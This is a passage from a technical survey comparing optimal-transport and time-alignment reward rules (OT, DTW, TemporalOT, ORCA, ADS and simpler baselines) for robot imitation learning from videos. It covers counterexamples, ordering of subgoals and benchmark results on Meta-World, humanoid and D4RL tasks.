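### The same divergence as a contest over rewards

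When the ground cost is a true distance, OT has an equivalent definition that doesn't mention matching:

OT(x, y) = maximum over f of (average of f over the demonstration − average of f over the learner's trajectory)

The maximum is over all functions f that satisfy |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ c(a, b) for every two states a and b, where c is the ground cost. Each f is a candidate reward function, and the OT cost is the learner's largest shortfall under any of them.

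For the cart, f(x) = x is such a function, since the reward rises by one unit with each stop further along. The total reward is then 9 for the demonstration, 6 for Late and 7 for Short. The shortfalls of 3 and 2 equal their OT costs.

Xiao et al. (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used this equivalence to connect OT with IRL. They started from a standard game in which one player picks the reward on which the learner falls furthest behind the expert, and the other picks a policy to close that gap. They proved that if the reward can change no faster than the ground cost, the learner minimises the Wasserstein distance, another name for this OT cost. Other classes of reward give other divergences. For instance, allowing any reward between −1 and 1 gives total variation, which ignores how far apart two states are.

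The best-known method of this type, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's states and actions from the learner's, and rewards the learner for behaviour the classifier mistakes for the expert's. This minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Both compare how often the expert and learner visit each state, but neither uses a ground cost to measure how far apart states are. Xiao and colleagues recover GAIL's objective from the transport formulation by setting the ground cost to a constant.

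The Jensen–Shannon divergence has no ground cost, so it doesn't measure how far the learner's positions are from the expert's. If the cart follows the demonstration to stop 2 but then waits at stop 4 instead of stop 3, the divergence between the visited positions is 0.28. If it waits at stop 400, the divergence is still 0.28, whereas the OT cost rises from 2 to 794. Zhu and colleagues point out that this causes problems in practice early in training, when the learner visits few of the expert's states and the classifier gives almost no indication of which way to go.

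Whether the learner inherits the expert's goal depends on the class of rewards. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a large family of imitation algorithms as contests of this kind. If the expert's objective belongs to the class, a learner that matches the expert on every reward in the class must do as well as the expert on that objective. If the match is slightly off, the shortfall grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. If the expert's objective lies outside the class, the guarantee does not apply.

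### Why single-frame rewards cannot express "A before B"

Without discounting, rewards that depend on one frame at a time cannot express objectives that depend on the order of frames. Suppose the task is to visit A and then B, and the reward is a for a frame at A and b for a frame at B. The total is a + b whichever is visited first. Reordering the frames of a longer trajectory also leaves its total unchanged.

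Discounting does not solve the problem, because no choice of a and b makes "A, then B" the single best attempt. "A, then B" now earns a + γb and "B, then A" earns b + γa, so the correct order earns more if a is larger than b. But then staying at A for both steps earns a + γa, which is higher still. If b is larger, staying at B is best, and if they are equal, all four attempts tie.

This argument holds only if the frame at B looks the same whether or not the learner has been to A, and often it doesn't. In the stick-and-bottle task, a frame that shows the bottle moving with the stick in the gripper is evidence that the arm picked up the stick first. A single-frame reward can express the order if the frame records enough of the history and the ground cost is sensitive to that part of the frame.

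Huey and colleagues apply the argument to optimal transport (OT). The true reward for a task with ordered subgoals depends on the history, so Swamy and colleagues' guarantee, which covers only single-frame rewards, does not apply. The OT divergence compares only how often the two trajectories visit each frame, even though the OT reward for a step depends on the rest of the trajectory through the transport plan.

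### What Fu and colleagues found wrong with the OT reward

*Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the loss of order with two three-frame trajectories. The demonstration (o₁, o₁, o₂) stays in one state and then moves to another. The attempt (o₁, o₂, o₁) moves there and comes back. Both contain two frames of o₁ and one of o₂, so the attempt gets the maximum reward of zero at every step. If o₁ is a cup in the gripper and o₂ is the cup on a shelf, a robot that puts the cup on the shelf and takes it down again gets the same reward as one that leaves it there.

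Fu and colleagues also observed that a step's reward depends on what the learner does later. Suppose the ground cost between o₁ and o₂ is 1 and identical frames share their cost equally, as they do in the Sinkhorn algorithm. A learner that starts at o₂ earns 0 for that first step if it then spends two steps at o₁, −1/2 if it stays at o₂ for one more step, and −2/3 if it stays for two. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the same action in the same state earns the same reward, and Fu and colleagues expect training to be less stable when it doesn't.

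Papagiannis and Li had already warned that the same state and action could receive very different rewards in different trajectories. They responded by training a network to find the features in which the learner's behaviour differs most from the expert's. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) lists both the loss of temporal order and the inconsistent rewards as known drawbacks of optimal transport.

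Ignoring order changes which attempts count as perfect, so it changes the inferred goal. The shifting rewards still sum to the negative of the divergence, so they can make the goal harder to learn but don't change it.

### TemporalOT

Fu and colleagues' remedy, TemporalOT, changes both the ground cost and the plan. The new ground cost compares short runs of frames:

ĉ(xᵢ, yⱼ) = (c(xᵢ, yⱼ) + c(xᵢ₊₁, yⱼ₊₁) + … + c(xᵢ₊ₖ₋₁, yⱼ₊ₖ₋₁)) / k

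This averages out noise in the visual features and also restores some sensitivity to order, because two frames now match well only if the frames after them match too. For the cart with k = 2, and with the last frame repeated where a run would go past the end, the OT cost of Scrambled (0, 3, 3, 2, 1) rises from 0 to 3. Late stays at 3 and Short rises from 2 to 2.5, so Short now ranks first even though it never reaches stop 3.

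A time mask changes the plan, using the same kind of window already applied to the cart. The mask has to forbid matches outside the window. If it only multiplied their costs by zero, the solver would choose those matches.

In using the mask, Fu and colleagues explicitly assume that the learner moves at about the same speed as the expert, so step numbers can stand in for progress through the task. If the expert paused for thirty steps before picking up the stick, a learner that went straight for it would be thirty steps ahead, and a ten-step window would prevent its grasp from being matched to the expert's.

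### Three counterexamples

For each of OT, DTW and TemporalOT, Huey and colleagues built a small grid world in which the reward fails to favour either the right order of subgoals or the completion of more of them. In the OT and TemporalOT grids, the demonstrator can cross several cells in one step, while the learner moves one cell at a time. The same failures occur in simpler worlds that are easy to check by hand.

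OT ignores the order in which the learner visits states, as an example on a ring of eight cells around a square shows. The demonstration jumps clockwise from corner to corner, and the learner walks around the ring, either clockwise or anticlockwise, from the same starting corner. Both walks visit every cell exactly once, so they have the same distribution over cells and the same OT cost, which is 4 with a mass of 1 per learner step. The anticlockwise walk reaches the corners in the wrong order, and DTW gives it a cost of 12, compared with 4 for the clockwise walk.

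DTW fails in a different way, by letting the learner stall. Suppose the demonstration on the cart's track is (0, 1, 5), and the learner has six steps and can move one stop per step. A learner that finishes the trip, (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5), passes stops 2, 3 and 4, which the demonstration skips. These add distances of 1, 2 and 1, for a total of 4. A learner that halts at stop 1 for good also totals 4, because its waiting steps match the demonstration's frame there exactly and only its last step must be matched to stop 5. A learner that waits at stop 1 and moves to stop 2 on its last step totals only 3, so DTW ranks this above finishing.

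The failure depends on the gap in the demonstration. If the recording had shown every stop, (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5), finishing would have a DTW cost of 0 and halting at stop 1 would have a cost of 10, because every later frame must still be matched. More generally, if the learner can copy the recording frame by frame, an exact copy has a cost of zero and an attempt that never reaches the last frame has a higher one. Stalling can be the best strategy only when the learner cannot keep up with the recording or when the ground cost does not distinguish the frames. Huey and colleagues add that stalling may also be a local optimum, where a learner gets stuck because small changes to its behaviour don't help.

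In the TemporalOT counterexample, a slow run that never finishes ranks above one that does. The demonstration visits stops (0, 1, 2, 6), and the learner has eight steps. OT and its variants give every demonstration frame the same mass, so each of the four frames must be matched to two learner steps. A slow learner that follows (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4) matches the first three frames perfectly and misses the last by 3 and 2, for a total distance of 5. A learner that goes straight to stop 6 and waits there, (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6), has a total distance of 9 because it moves past the early stops too soon.

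Huey and colleagues attribute this failure partly to the mask, which keeps the matching close to the diagonal of the plan. However, plain OT, which has no mask, gives the same costs of 5 and 9 on the straight track. Requiring every frame to receive an equal share of the learner's time is enough to cause the failure, so widening the mask's window would not fix it.

### Rewarding ordered coverage

Huey and colleagues' own reward, ORCA (ordered coverage alignment), drops the requirement of equal shares. It starts by converting the ground cost into a score between 0 and 1, which they treat as the probability that the learner at step t is at demonstration frame j:

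P(t, j) = exp(−λ c(xₜ, yⱼ))

The parameter λ sets how quickly the score falls with distance, and they use λ = 1. The algorithm then fills in a table in which C(t, j) measures how well the learner has covered the first j frames in order by step t:

C(t, j) = the larger of C(t−1, j) and C(t, j−1) × P(t, j)

The first term keeps any coverage the learner has already achieved. The second is the coverage of the earlier frames multiplied by how close the learner is to frame j now. The table's first column has no earlier frames to cover, so C(t, 1) is the highest P(t, 1) so far.

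The reward at step t is C(t, m−1) P(t, m), where m is the number of demonstration frames. This product rewards the learner only while it is at the final frame, whereas C(t, m) would keep rewarding it after it left, because the maximum never falls.

The cart's totals, with λ = 1, are:

| Attempt | ORCA total |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of the demonstration | 2.14 |
| Late | 1.14 |
| Short | 0.41 |
| Scrambled | 0.34 |

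Late ranks above the two attempts that end at the wrong stop. ORCA also corrects the stalling example. With the demonstration (0, 1, 5), finishing the trip earns 1.57 and halting at stop 1 earns 0.09.

A lemma in Huey and colleagues' appendix shows why. Applied repeatedly, it implies that −log C(t, j) is λ times the minimum cost of an ordered matching that pairs each demonstration frame with one learner step and leaves the other learner steps unmatched. ORCA's coverage is therefore a one-sided version of DTW. Ordinary DTW adds a cost for every stop the learner passes between 1 and 5, which makes stalling attractive, while ORCA adds no cost for those steps.

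Because C(t, j) uses only the steps up to t, later behaviour cannot change an earlier reward. But the reward still depends on the past, which the current state may not reveal. Huey and colleagues therefore give the policy one extra input, the fraction of the episode that has elapsed.

Two propositions describe how ORCA rewards progress through subgoals. Under the first, an attempt that visits subgoal j−1 in time earns more than an otherwise identical attempt that reaches subgoal j before j−1, at the step where both are at j. Under the second, a learner that moves from j−1 towards j, getting closer than either learner has been before, earns more at that step than one that stays at j−1.

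Both proofs show that coverage of subgoal j is strictly higher, then infer that the reward is higher too. This inference can fail because a later subgoal's coverage may already have reached its maximum earlier in the attempt. With subgoals at stops 0, 1, 11 and 12, the attempts (1, 11, 11, 1) and (1, 11, 0, 1) earn the same reward at step 4, although only the second has visited stop 0. The ranking can also reverse. At step 3, (1, 0, 1) earns less than (1, 11, 1), although only the first has visited stop 0, because it visited stop 0 instead of stop 11. Both propositions also concern only the reward at one step, not which policy training will find.

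### What ORCA ignores

Under ORCA, a learner can follow the demonstration at any pace, but the fastest gets the highest return because ORCA rewards time spent in the final state. If the demonstration is (0, 1, 1, 1, 2), an exact copy gets a return of 2.11, while a learner that skips the wait, (0, 1, 2, 2, 2), gets 3.37. Skipping the wait is right for the pause in the stick-and-bottle video. But a robot trained this way to glue parts together would let go before the glue set, unless the frames showed the glue drying.

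Unmatched learner steps also carry no penalty, so the arm can take any path between two subgoals, and a detour only adds time. If the demonstrator took a wide arc to avoid a glass, the reward encourages the learner to follow the arc only if the recorded frames along it are themselves subgoals that the learner has to cover.

A third weakness is that the learner can skip part of a subgoal and still collect most of the reward. Suppose that covering a subgoal properly takes two extra steps, while passing nearby leaves a distance of 0.1 between the visual features. Passing nearby multiplies all later rewards by e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. Without discounting, the proper visit earns more reward only if the shortcut would leave the learner more than 21 steps at the final frame.

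Huey and colleagues saw this happen in the stick-and-bottle task. The arm starts near the stick, so a policy trained only on ORCA got partial credit for the early frames without grasping anything, and it went directly to the bottle. They fixed this by training with TemporalOT for the first half of the run, which teaches the policy to spend equal time on each subgoal, and then switching to ORCA. The resulting policy grasped the stick quickly and pushed the bottle with it. Although TemporalOT rewards the wrong pace, it helped here because it made the policy attempt every stage.

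A demonstration may also contain a frame that the learner cannot reach, for instance because its arm is too short. Huey and colleagues expect the policy to fail in that case. The unreachable frame multiplies the coverage of every later frame by a number below 1, which may leave too little reward to learn from.

### Matching pairs of states

In *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport*, Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues keep OT but match transitions, as in the cart example, instead of single states. They argue that enforcing a local order gives the learner a better signal when the expert's actions are unavailable. In their comparison on simulated walking and running tasks, matching single states did about as well in most environments but much worse in one, a two-legged walker.

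*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) also matches pairs of consecutive states, but uses the contest over reward functions instead of computing a transport plan. Zhu and colleagues describe another variant, AILOT, which pairs each state with one a fixed number of steps later. AILOT compares these pairs in a learned representation meant to capture where the agent is heading, so similar-looking states match poorly if they lead to different places.

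Matching pairs of consecutive states enlarges the class of rewards from functions of one state to functions of two. These can express "from A directly to B" but not "A at some point before B". Suppose a cart starts at stop 1, fetches something from stop 0, returns, fetches something from stop 2 and returns again. Its trajectory is (1, 0, 1, 2, 1), and the opposite order gives (1, 2, 1, 0, 1). Both trajectories contain the transitions 1→0, 0→1, 1→2 and 2→1 once each, so the divergence between their transition distributions is zero. Robots that return to a home position between jobs produce trajectories like these. Comparing longer runs of frames stops helping once the robot waits at home for longer than the run.

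### How much the proofs establish

Huey and colleagues state each counterexample as a claim that the reward fails in at least one task. One such task is enough to refute a general claim that OT respects order or that DTW ensures completion. But the designer picks the task, and each failure needs particular conditions. The ring has to be passable in both directions, the demonstration has to move faster than the learner for stalling to be optimal under DTW, and the slow run has to hit a time limit before it reaches the end.

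Even where the conditions hold, training may not lead the learner to the flawed behaviour, or the ground cost may be so noisy that the matching rule makes little difference. The proofs don't establish how often any of this happens, so researchers have to estimate it by training learners with different matching rules on the same tasks and counting how many succeed.

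## Experiments with demonstrations timed differently from the learner

Most experiments that compare matching rules use Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot arm presses buttons, opens doors or moves objects. The researchers train the same learner several times and change only the rule that converts a video into rewards. The simulator can detect whether a door is open or a ball is in the basket, but most of these experiments use that information only to grade the finished policy.

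### Demonstrations at the learner's own pace

TemporalOT assumes that the learner moves about as fast as the demonstrator, and Fu and colleagues tested it under that condition. They used nine Meta-World tasks with two videos each, changed the goal position for every attempt, and counted an attempt as successful if the task was complete at the last step. TemporalOT succeeded in 61.1% of attempts. Plain OT succeeded in 35.5% with a discount factor of 0.9, which TemporalOT also used, and in 27.8% with 0.99.

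Removing the time window lowered success, as did going back to a ground cost that compares single frames instead of runs of three. The window mattered more for opening a door, and the ground cost mattered more for pushing a bottle with a stick. Some of the improvement therefore came from comparing frames better rather than from changing which frames the rule could match.

Results from Huey and colleagues suggest that the window may have contributed little. They used the three-frame ground cost with every rule they tested. With matched timing, plain OT then averaged 0.47 and TemporalOT 0.43, each with a standard error of 0.03, on a scale where 1 equals the demonstrator's performance. On the nine tasks that both papers used, the averages are 0.44 and 0.39. Huey and colleagues used one video per task and graded the policies differently, so this is not an exact repeat of the earlier experiment.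 *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* reports a later comparison in which rules with a time constraint again did better when the learner gathered its own experience.

### What a low discount factor adds

Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 raised plain OT's success rate on two of Fu and colleagues' tasks, from 0% to 76.6% at lifting a basketball to the hoop and from 0% to 48.8% at pushing a bottle with a stick. On the other seven tasks, average success fell from 35.8% to 27.8%.

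With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 50 steps ahead counts about 60% as much as an immediate one. With a factor of 0.9, it counts about 0.5% as much, so the learner effectively plans only about ten steps ahead.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, used the basketball task to explain why short-sightedness can help. When they trained the arm on only the first part of the video, it quickly learned to grasp the ball. When they used the whole video, it swept the ball out of the camera's view and moved its empty gripper to the basket.

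During training on the whole video, the arm sometimes lifted the ball. It received slightly more reward at first than when it swept the ball away, but much less later, because it usually soon dropped the ball or failed to carry it to the basket. The learner therefore came to value lifting less than sweeping. With a low discount factor, the later losses barely affect the decision to grasp, so the arm has time to become good at grasping.

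The discount factor makes the learner concentrate on whichever demonstration frames it can match soon. If the arm starts where the demonstrator started, those are the opening frames of the video. The order therefore comes from the shared starting position, since the discount factor contains no information about which frame should come first.

A short-sighted learner may neglect the end of the task, so Liu and colleagues raise the discount factor as training progresses. Their method, automatic discount scheduling (ADS), tracks the number of demonstration steps, k, that the learner can follow. To update k, ADS finds the demonstration frame most similar to each of the learner's first k + 1 steps and lists the frame numbers. It then measures the longest increasing subsequence, the longest list of rising numbers that remains after deleting some entries. If this is at least 90% as long as the shortest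 one between any two expert videos, k goes up by one.

For the cart, with the demonstration (0, 1, 2, 3, 3) and ties going to the earlier frame, the frames of Late match demonstration frames 1, 1, 2, 3, 4. The longest increasing subsequence has length 4, the same as for an exact copy, compared with 3 for Short and 2 for Scrambled. So the progress measure is sensitive to order and tolerates a delay, unlike the OT reward that the learner receives, which ignores order and penalizes delay.

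The discount factor is then

γ = α^(1/k)

with α = 0.2, which means that no reward after step k counts for more than 20% of the first one. The factor is 0.85 when the learner can follow ten steps and 0.97 when it can follow fifty.

With ten videos per task, ADS had the highest final success rate on seven of nine Meta-World tasks, and it consistently did better than fixed discount factors of 0.9, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99. The advantage disappeared in Fu and colleagues' experiment, which had only two videos per task and goals that moved. ADS averaged 35.9% there, against 35.5% for plain OT with a fixed factor of 0.9. On the basketball task, ADS reached 42.2% and plain OT 76.6%.

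### Demonstrations that speed up partway

Huey and colleagues tested what happens when the demonstrator's pace changes within a video. They used ten Meta-World tasks with one video each. They kept the first fifth of each video at its original speed and sped up the rest by a factor of five to ten, dropping frames to do so.

The experiments measured the number of steps the robot spent with the task completed, divided by the demonstrator's number in the same time. A robot that finishes sooner than the demonstrator can therefore score above 1. The comparison also included a simple threshold rule, which counts how many video frames the robot has reached, in order, and rewards it for approaching the next one.

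| Matching rule | Original timing | Sped up after the first fifth |
|---|---|---|
| DTW | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| OT | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| TemporalOT | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Threshold rule | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| ORCA without pretraining | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| ORCA | 0.57 | 0.50 |

When the video's timing changed, OT's return fell by more than nine-tenths and ORCA's fell by about an eighth. The threshold rule had been well behind OT and TemporalOT with the original timing, but it overtook both. This is the clearest evidence so far that the matching rule can determine whether a robot learns a task, because the robot, the tasks and the visual features were the same in both columns.

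Speeding up a video also removes frames and the information in them. This loss cannot fully explain the failures, because ORCA learned from the same shortened videos.

OT does so badly here because it gives each remaining frame an equal share of the learner's time. Suppose the original video has 100 frames, and the edited version keeps the first 20 but only 8 to 16 of the other 80. The opening fifth of the movement then takes up between 56% and 71% of the attempt. If the attempt lasts 100 steps, the learner has at most 44 steps for the part that took the demonstrator 80.

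A uniform change of speed leaves these shares unchanged. Fu and colleagues tested TemporalOT with videos that kept only every second, third or fourth frame. On the basketball task, success fell from 94.4% to 91.8%, 77.2% and 43.8% respectively. Doubling the speed had little effect, and they attribute the larger losses at higher speeds to missing frames. Huey and colleagues stretched TemporalOT's time window to allow for a demonstrator who is uniformly faster or slower, so a difference in overall speed does not explain TemporalOT's low score in their experiment.

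The averages depend heavily on a few tasks. Door-close, door-open, window-open and stick-push account for more than three-quarters of ORCA's total return on the sped-up videos, and no rule scored above 0.08 on hand-insert, push or basketball. The average for ORCA without pretraining rose from 0.33 to 0.49, but only because of door-open, where its return went from 0.00 to 1.60. Its average on the other nine tasks stayed at 0.37. Huey and colleagues trained each policy only three times per task, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

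The grading also favours ORCA somewhat. A robot scores highly if it finishes the task early and stays there, which is the behaviour ORCA rewards, but scores close to zero if it finishes just before time runs out. Counting completed tasks, as Fu and colleagues do, might have shown a smaller gap.

### Different amounts of misalignment

In another experiment, Huey and colleagues varied how uneven the timing was. They divided the videos for three tasks into five equal segments and changed the speed of either one or three randomly chosen segments. Some segments ran two to ten times faster, and others ran two to six times slower. They then sorted the videos into low-misalignment and high-misalignment groups by how much the segment lengths varied.

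As misalignment increased, ORCA kept a higher return than TemporalOT, whose return dropped sharply even at the low level. Slow videos were harder than fast ones for both rules. When ORCA failed, the arm usually made roughly the right movements but missed details such as lining up the gripper with the object. Huey and colleagues suspect that the visual features respond more to the position of the arm than to these details. The first half of ORCA's training used the TemporalOT reward, which may also have given it a poor start.

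All these changes are artificial, since each altered video shows the same efficient movement by a scripted policy, played at different speeds. A person who hesitates may also drift, correct a mistake or try a grasp twice, which adds states to the trajectory as well as time. The experiment measures tolerance of uneven timing, but not of the less direct routes that real demonstrations may take.

### What the failing robots did

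In the door-opening video, the arm hooks the handle and then pulls the door open very quickly. A robot trained with TemporalOT moved slowly through every stage and ran out of time before the door was open. TemporalOT rewards spending an equal share of time on each frame of the video, so this behaviour is good evidence that the robot had inferred the goal of matching its time at each stage to the number of frames that stage has in the video.

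A robot trained with DTW to pull a lever stalled at an intermediate stage. Huey and colleagues' counterexample shows that DTW can score stalling as highly as finishing when the video moves too fast for the learner to follow, as the sped-up videos do. But DTW also did badly with the original timing, scoring 0.21 to OT's 0.47, even though the robot could have copied the movement closely, with a DTW cost near zero. The low score with the original timing is therefore more likely to reflect training that got stuck, or noise in the visual features, than an objective that favors stalling.

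Huey and colleagues found that plain OT matched late video frames to early steps of the robot's attempt in the stick-and-bottle task. They argue that this rewards the robot for doing things in the wrong order and makes training difficult. Either effect would lower the return, and the experiment does not separate them.

On the same task with the original timing, ORCA without pretraining had a return of 0.00, and the robot pushed the bottle without the stick. With TemporalOT pretraining, ORCA had a return of 0.48, and the robot used the stick. Both robots finished training on the same reward, so at least one must have settled on behaviour that was not the best available under that reward. A robot's behaviour after training is therefore not always a reliable guide to the goal its reward defines.

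Pretraining was generally important when the timing matched. Without it, ORCA's average fell from 0.57 to 0.33, below plain OT's. A reward that tolerates timing differences was not enough to make the robot learn well, even though an exact copy of the video would have earned a high return.

### Humanoid tasks

Huey and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid to move its arms into four different poses without falling over. Each demonstration was a sequence of ten images that blended the starting pose into the final one, and the humanoid had 120 steps. Its return was the number of steps it spent standing in approximately the right pose.

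| Matching rule | Average return over four poses |
|---|---|
| DTW | 5.1 |
| TemporalOT | 6.55 |
| Threshold rule | 10.4 |
| OT | 14.7 |
| ORCA | 43.3 |
| ORCA without pretraining | 62.9 |

ORCA's return is about three times that of plain OT. Huey and colleagues describe it as 6.6 times that of the best frame-matching method, but they are comparing it with TemporalOT, which did worse than OT here. On one of the four poses, with both arms down, OT scored 30.4 and ORCA 33.4, while ORCA without pretraining scored 19.7.

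OT and TemporalOT had little chance of scoring well on this measure because, with ten images and 120 steps, they allot only 12 steps to each image. A robot that followed either rule perfectly would hold the final pose for 12 steps, plus any steps in earlier poses that were close enough to count. Their low returns therefore come partly from the goal these rules set and need not mean that the robot failed to learn it. Huey and colleagues add another explanation, that a humanoid struggles to keep its balance while holding each intermediate pose.

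Pretraining with TemporalOT lowered ORCA's average here because TemporalOT almost never succeeded. Although this pretraining had taught the robot arm to pick up the stick, it gave the humanoid a poor starting policy and left it half as much time to learn from the ORCA reward. For the pose with both arms out, ORCA scored 72.7 without pretraining and 8.5 with it.

### Different starting positions

In *TimeRewarder*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) raise two objections to these matching rules. Their method trains a network to estimate how far apart in time two video frames are, then rewards the robot for each step that looks like forward progress. They tested it on ten Meta-World tasks with 100 videos each and gave every reinforcement learner an extra reward for completing the task. They also varied the starting positions of the robot and the objects much more widely than usual.

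TemporalOT's success rate was then close to zero, no better than plain OT or ADS. Their explanation is that OT-based rules rely on the robot and the demonstrator starting from nearly identical positions, so that similar images tend to come from the same stage of the task. Otherwise, the robot may be at the right stage but look quite different from the video, and TemporalOT's time window rules out matches that might have been better. This fits the idea that a low discount factor works by exploiting a shared start.

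The test was also hard for TemporalOT in other ways. Training lasted 200,000 steps and the standard discount factor was 0.99, whereas Fu and colleagues trained for a million steps with a factor of 0.9. In their door-opening experiment, TemporalOT reached 16.6% success after 100,000 steps, 57.8% after 500,000 and 78.4% at the end. A near-zero result after 200,000 steps may therefore partly reflect slow learning.

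The second objection is that ORCA's results vary greatly from task to task and that it lets the robot skip frames without a penalty. ORCA did better than ADS on some tasks, and it does penalize skipping. Every missed frame lowers its reward, though only slightly if the frame looks much like one the robot visited. The penalties also accumulate over a long video, even if the robot follows every stage reasonably well. Both problems get worse when the features miss small but important details.

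### Alignment rewards with other learners

In *ReGIL*, Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues (2026) compared three rewards in a system that learns from a single demonstration with recorded actions. Early in training, the system finds the part of the demonstration that best matches what the robot has just seen and replays the expert's actions from there. It saves successful attempts and later imitates them. All three versions explored this way, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reward better than comparing complete systems would.

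One reward compared the robot's current image with a single image from the demonstration. The second was TemporalOT, and the third was subsequence DTW, which aligns the robot's last five images with any stretch of the demonstration instead of the whole. Both alignment rewards clearly outperformed the single-image reward. Subsequence DTW did better than TemporalOT on Meta-World and about as well on LIBERO, a collection of longer household tasks. Zhang and colleagues call the choice between local and global alignment a trade-off.

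By itself, the subsequence DTW reward scores standing still as highly as a perfect performance. If the robot starts where the demonstrator did and never moves, all five recent images match the first frame of the demonstration, so the cost is zero and the robot earns the maximum reward at every step. Zhang and colleagues' robots still learned to complete the tasks. The replayed actions and saved successes presumably made up for this flaw, so a poor ranking of trajectories does less damage when other parts of the system also steer the robot towards the goal.

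Plain OT can also do well with uneven timing if it compares only short stretches. In *FOCUS*, Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues (2026) trained simulated bodies to move, including a humanoid with 152 muscles. The system compared each short stretch of the learner's movement with several randomly chosen stretches of expert movement and gave the most weight to the closest ones. One version compared matching steps directly, and another used OT with the same ground cost.

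The OT version had the higher average return on all four tasks, although all versions came close to the expert on the simplest one, a hopping robot. OT's insensitivity to order probably matters less here than in Meta-World, because a short stretch of running can't be rearranged much and the order of the strides doesn't matter. Cândido Ramos and colleagues tested only repetitive movement and leave tasks such as handling objects for future work.

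### Wrong goals, poor features and failed training

Fu, Huey and Liu and their respective colleagues all used the same image network, ResNet-50, for the ground cost in their Meta-World comparisons of matching rules. Fu and colleagues show that this choice can affect the inferred goal. In the hand-insert task, a robot must put a brown block into a hole in a table of a similar colour. Robots trained with OT, ADS and TemporalOT tended to copy the arm's movement and leave the block behind. The network's features barely reflected the block, so an attempt that left it behind scored almost perfectly under all three rules.

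On the humanoid tasks, training failed with standard image networks under every matching rule, so Huey and colleagues had to train a network to estimate joint positions before they could make any comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' system, average success on LIBERO was 47% with one image network, 17% with another and 1.7% with a third. These gaps are as large as many of those between matching rules, though the reward accounts for only part of them because the system also used the network to select which actions to replay.

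A robot can also have a low success rate even when its goal is correct. Fu and colleagues trained one robot on the simulator's test of success, with a reward of 1 when the task was complete and 0 otherwise. It succeeded in only 20.8% of attempts, less often than with plain OT, and never succeeded at the basketball task. The reward described the task correctly but gave the robot nothing to learn from until it succeeded by accident.

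Scoring a successful attempt and the robot's failed attempt with the same matching rule can show whether the problem is a wrong goal or failed training. The rule is at fault if the failed attempt scores higher, whereas a higher score for the successful attempt means the robot failed to find it. In Liu and colleagues' basketball task, a close copy of the video would have had a much lower OT cost than sweeping the ball away, so the robot's mistake came from training. For TemporalOT and the sped-up door video, the shares of time suggest that the rule is at fault, because a robot that opened the door promptly would leave the early frames too soon and could score worse than one that never finished. Huey and colleagues demonstrate this reversal in a grid world but do not report the corresponding scores for the robot arm.

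## Benchmarks where the matching rule matters little, and where it matters

Huey and colleagues found large differences between matching rules when the demonstrator's pace changed partway through a video. Many standard benchmarks have no such change, and the choice of rule can matter much less on them. In *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, Dong, Omori and Ross tested four rules on 32 benchmarks to see how simple a rule can be before the learner does worse.

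The four rules compared differ in how they measure closeness to the demonstration and whether they take time order into account. OT and TemporalOT, which is OT with a time window, measure closeness by solving a transport problem. Min-Dist and Seg-Match only look up the nearest demonstration state. The comparison does not include DTW, ORCA or any other rule that stretches time.

### Two simpler rules

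Min-Dist rewards each learner step by its distance from the nearest state anywhere in the demonstration:

rᵢ = −minimum over j of c(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Min-Dist is OT without the requirement that the demonstration's steps receive equal shares of mass. The learner can therefore ignore whole stretches of the demonstration without penalty. In the cart example, Late, Short and Scrambled all get a perfect score, and so does a cart that never leaves stop 0. Among five-step trajectories that start at stop 0, 256 score perfectly under Min-Dist, compared with 12 under OT and 4 under DTW. If the cart can move at most one stop per step, 34 of the 256 are still possible.

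Seg-Match divides the demonstration into as many consecutive segments as the learner has steps, and compares learner step i with the nearest state in segment i. If the demonstration is twice as long as the learner's attempt, each segment has two states. If the lengths are equal, each segment has one state and Seg-Match becomes the pointwise sum. If the demonstration is shorter, Seg-Match compares learner step i with demonstration state i until the demonstration ends, then compares the remaining learner steps with its final state. Seg-Match therefore allows for a demonstrator who was uniformly slower than the learner, but not for one who was faster.

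### Learning from recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner gets a fixed set of recorded trajectories and never acts during training. Dong and colleagues used 23 datasets from the standard D4RL collection. Nine record bodies running or hopping in the MuJoCo physics simulator, six record a four-legged robot crossing a maze (AntMaze), and eight record a robot hand (Adroit). For each dataset, they took the trajectory with the highest task score as the only demonstration, deleted the task rewards, and used each matching rule to assign new ones. They then trained an offline learner on the relabelled data.

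The table gives total scores, to which each dataset contributes about 0 for random behaviour and 100 for an expert. IQL, ReBRAC and TD3+BC are offline learning algorithms. Unless marked Euclidean, the ground cost is cosine distance, which compares the directions of two state vectors and ignores their lengths.

| Benchmarks and learner | OT | TemporalOT | Seg-Match | Min-Dist | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
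| MuJoCo, IQL | 662 | 695 | 709 | 679 | 709 |
| MuJoCo, IQL, Euclidean | 698 | 660 | 691 | 692 | 709 |
| MuJoCo, TD3+BC | 631 | 647 | 599 | 602 | 683 |
| MuJoCo, ReBRAC, default settings | 729 | 731 | 680 | 748 | 796 |
| MuJoCo, ReBRAC, tuned | 752 | 759 | 759 | 758 | 796 |
| AntMaze, IQL | 385 | 383 | 384 | 404 | 390 |
| AntMaze, IQL, Euclidean | 387 | 391 | 392 | 388 | 390 |
| Adroit, IQL | 137 | 140 | 134 | 129 | 148 |

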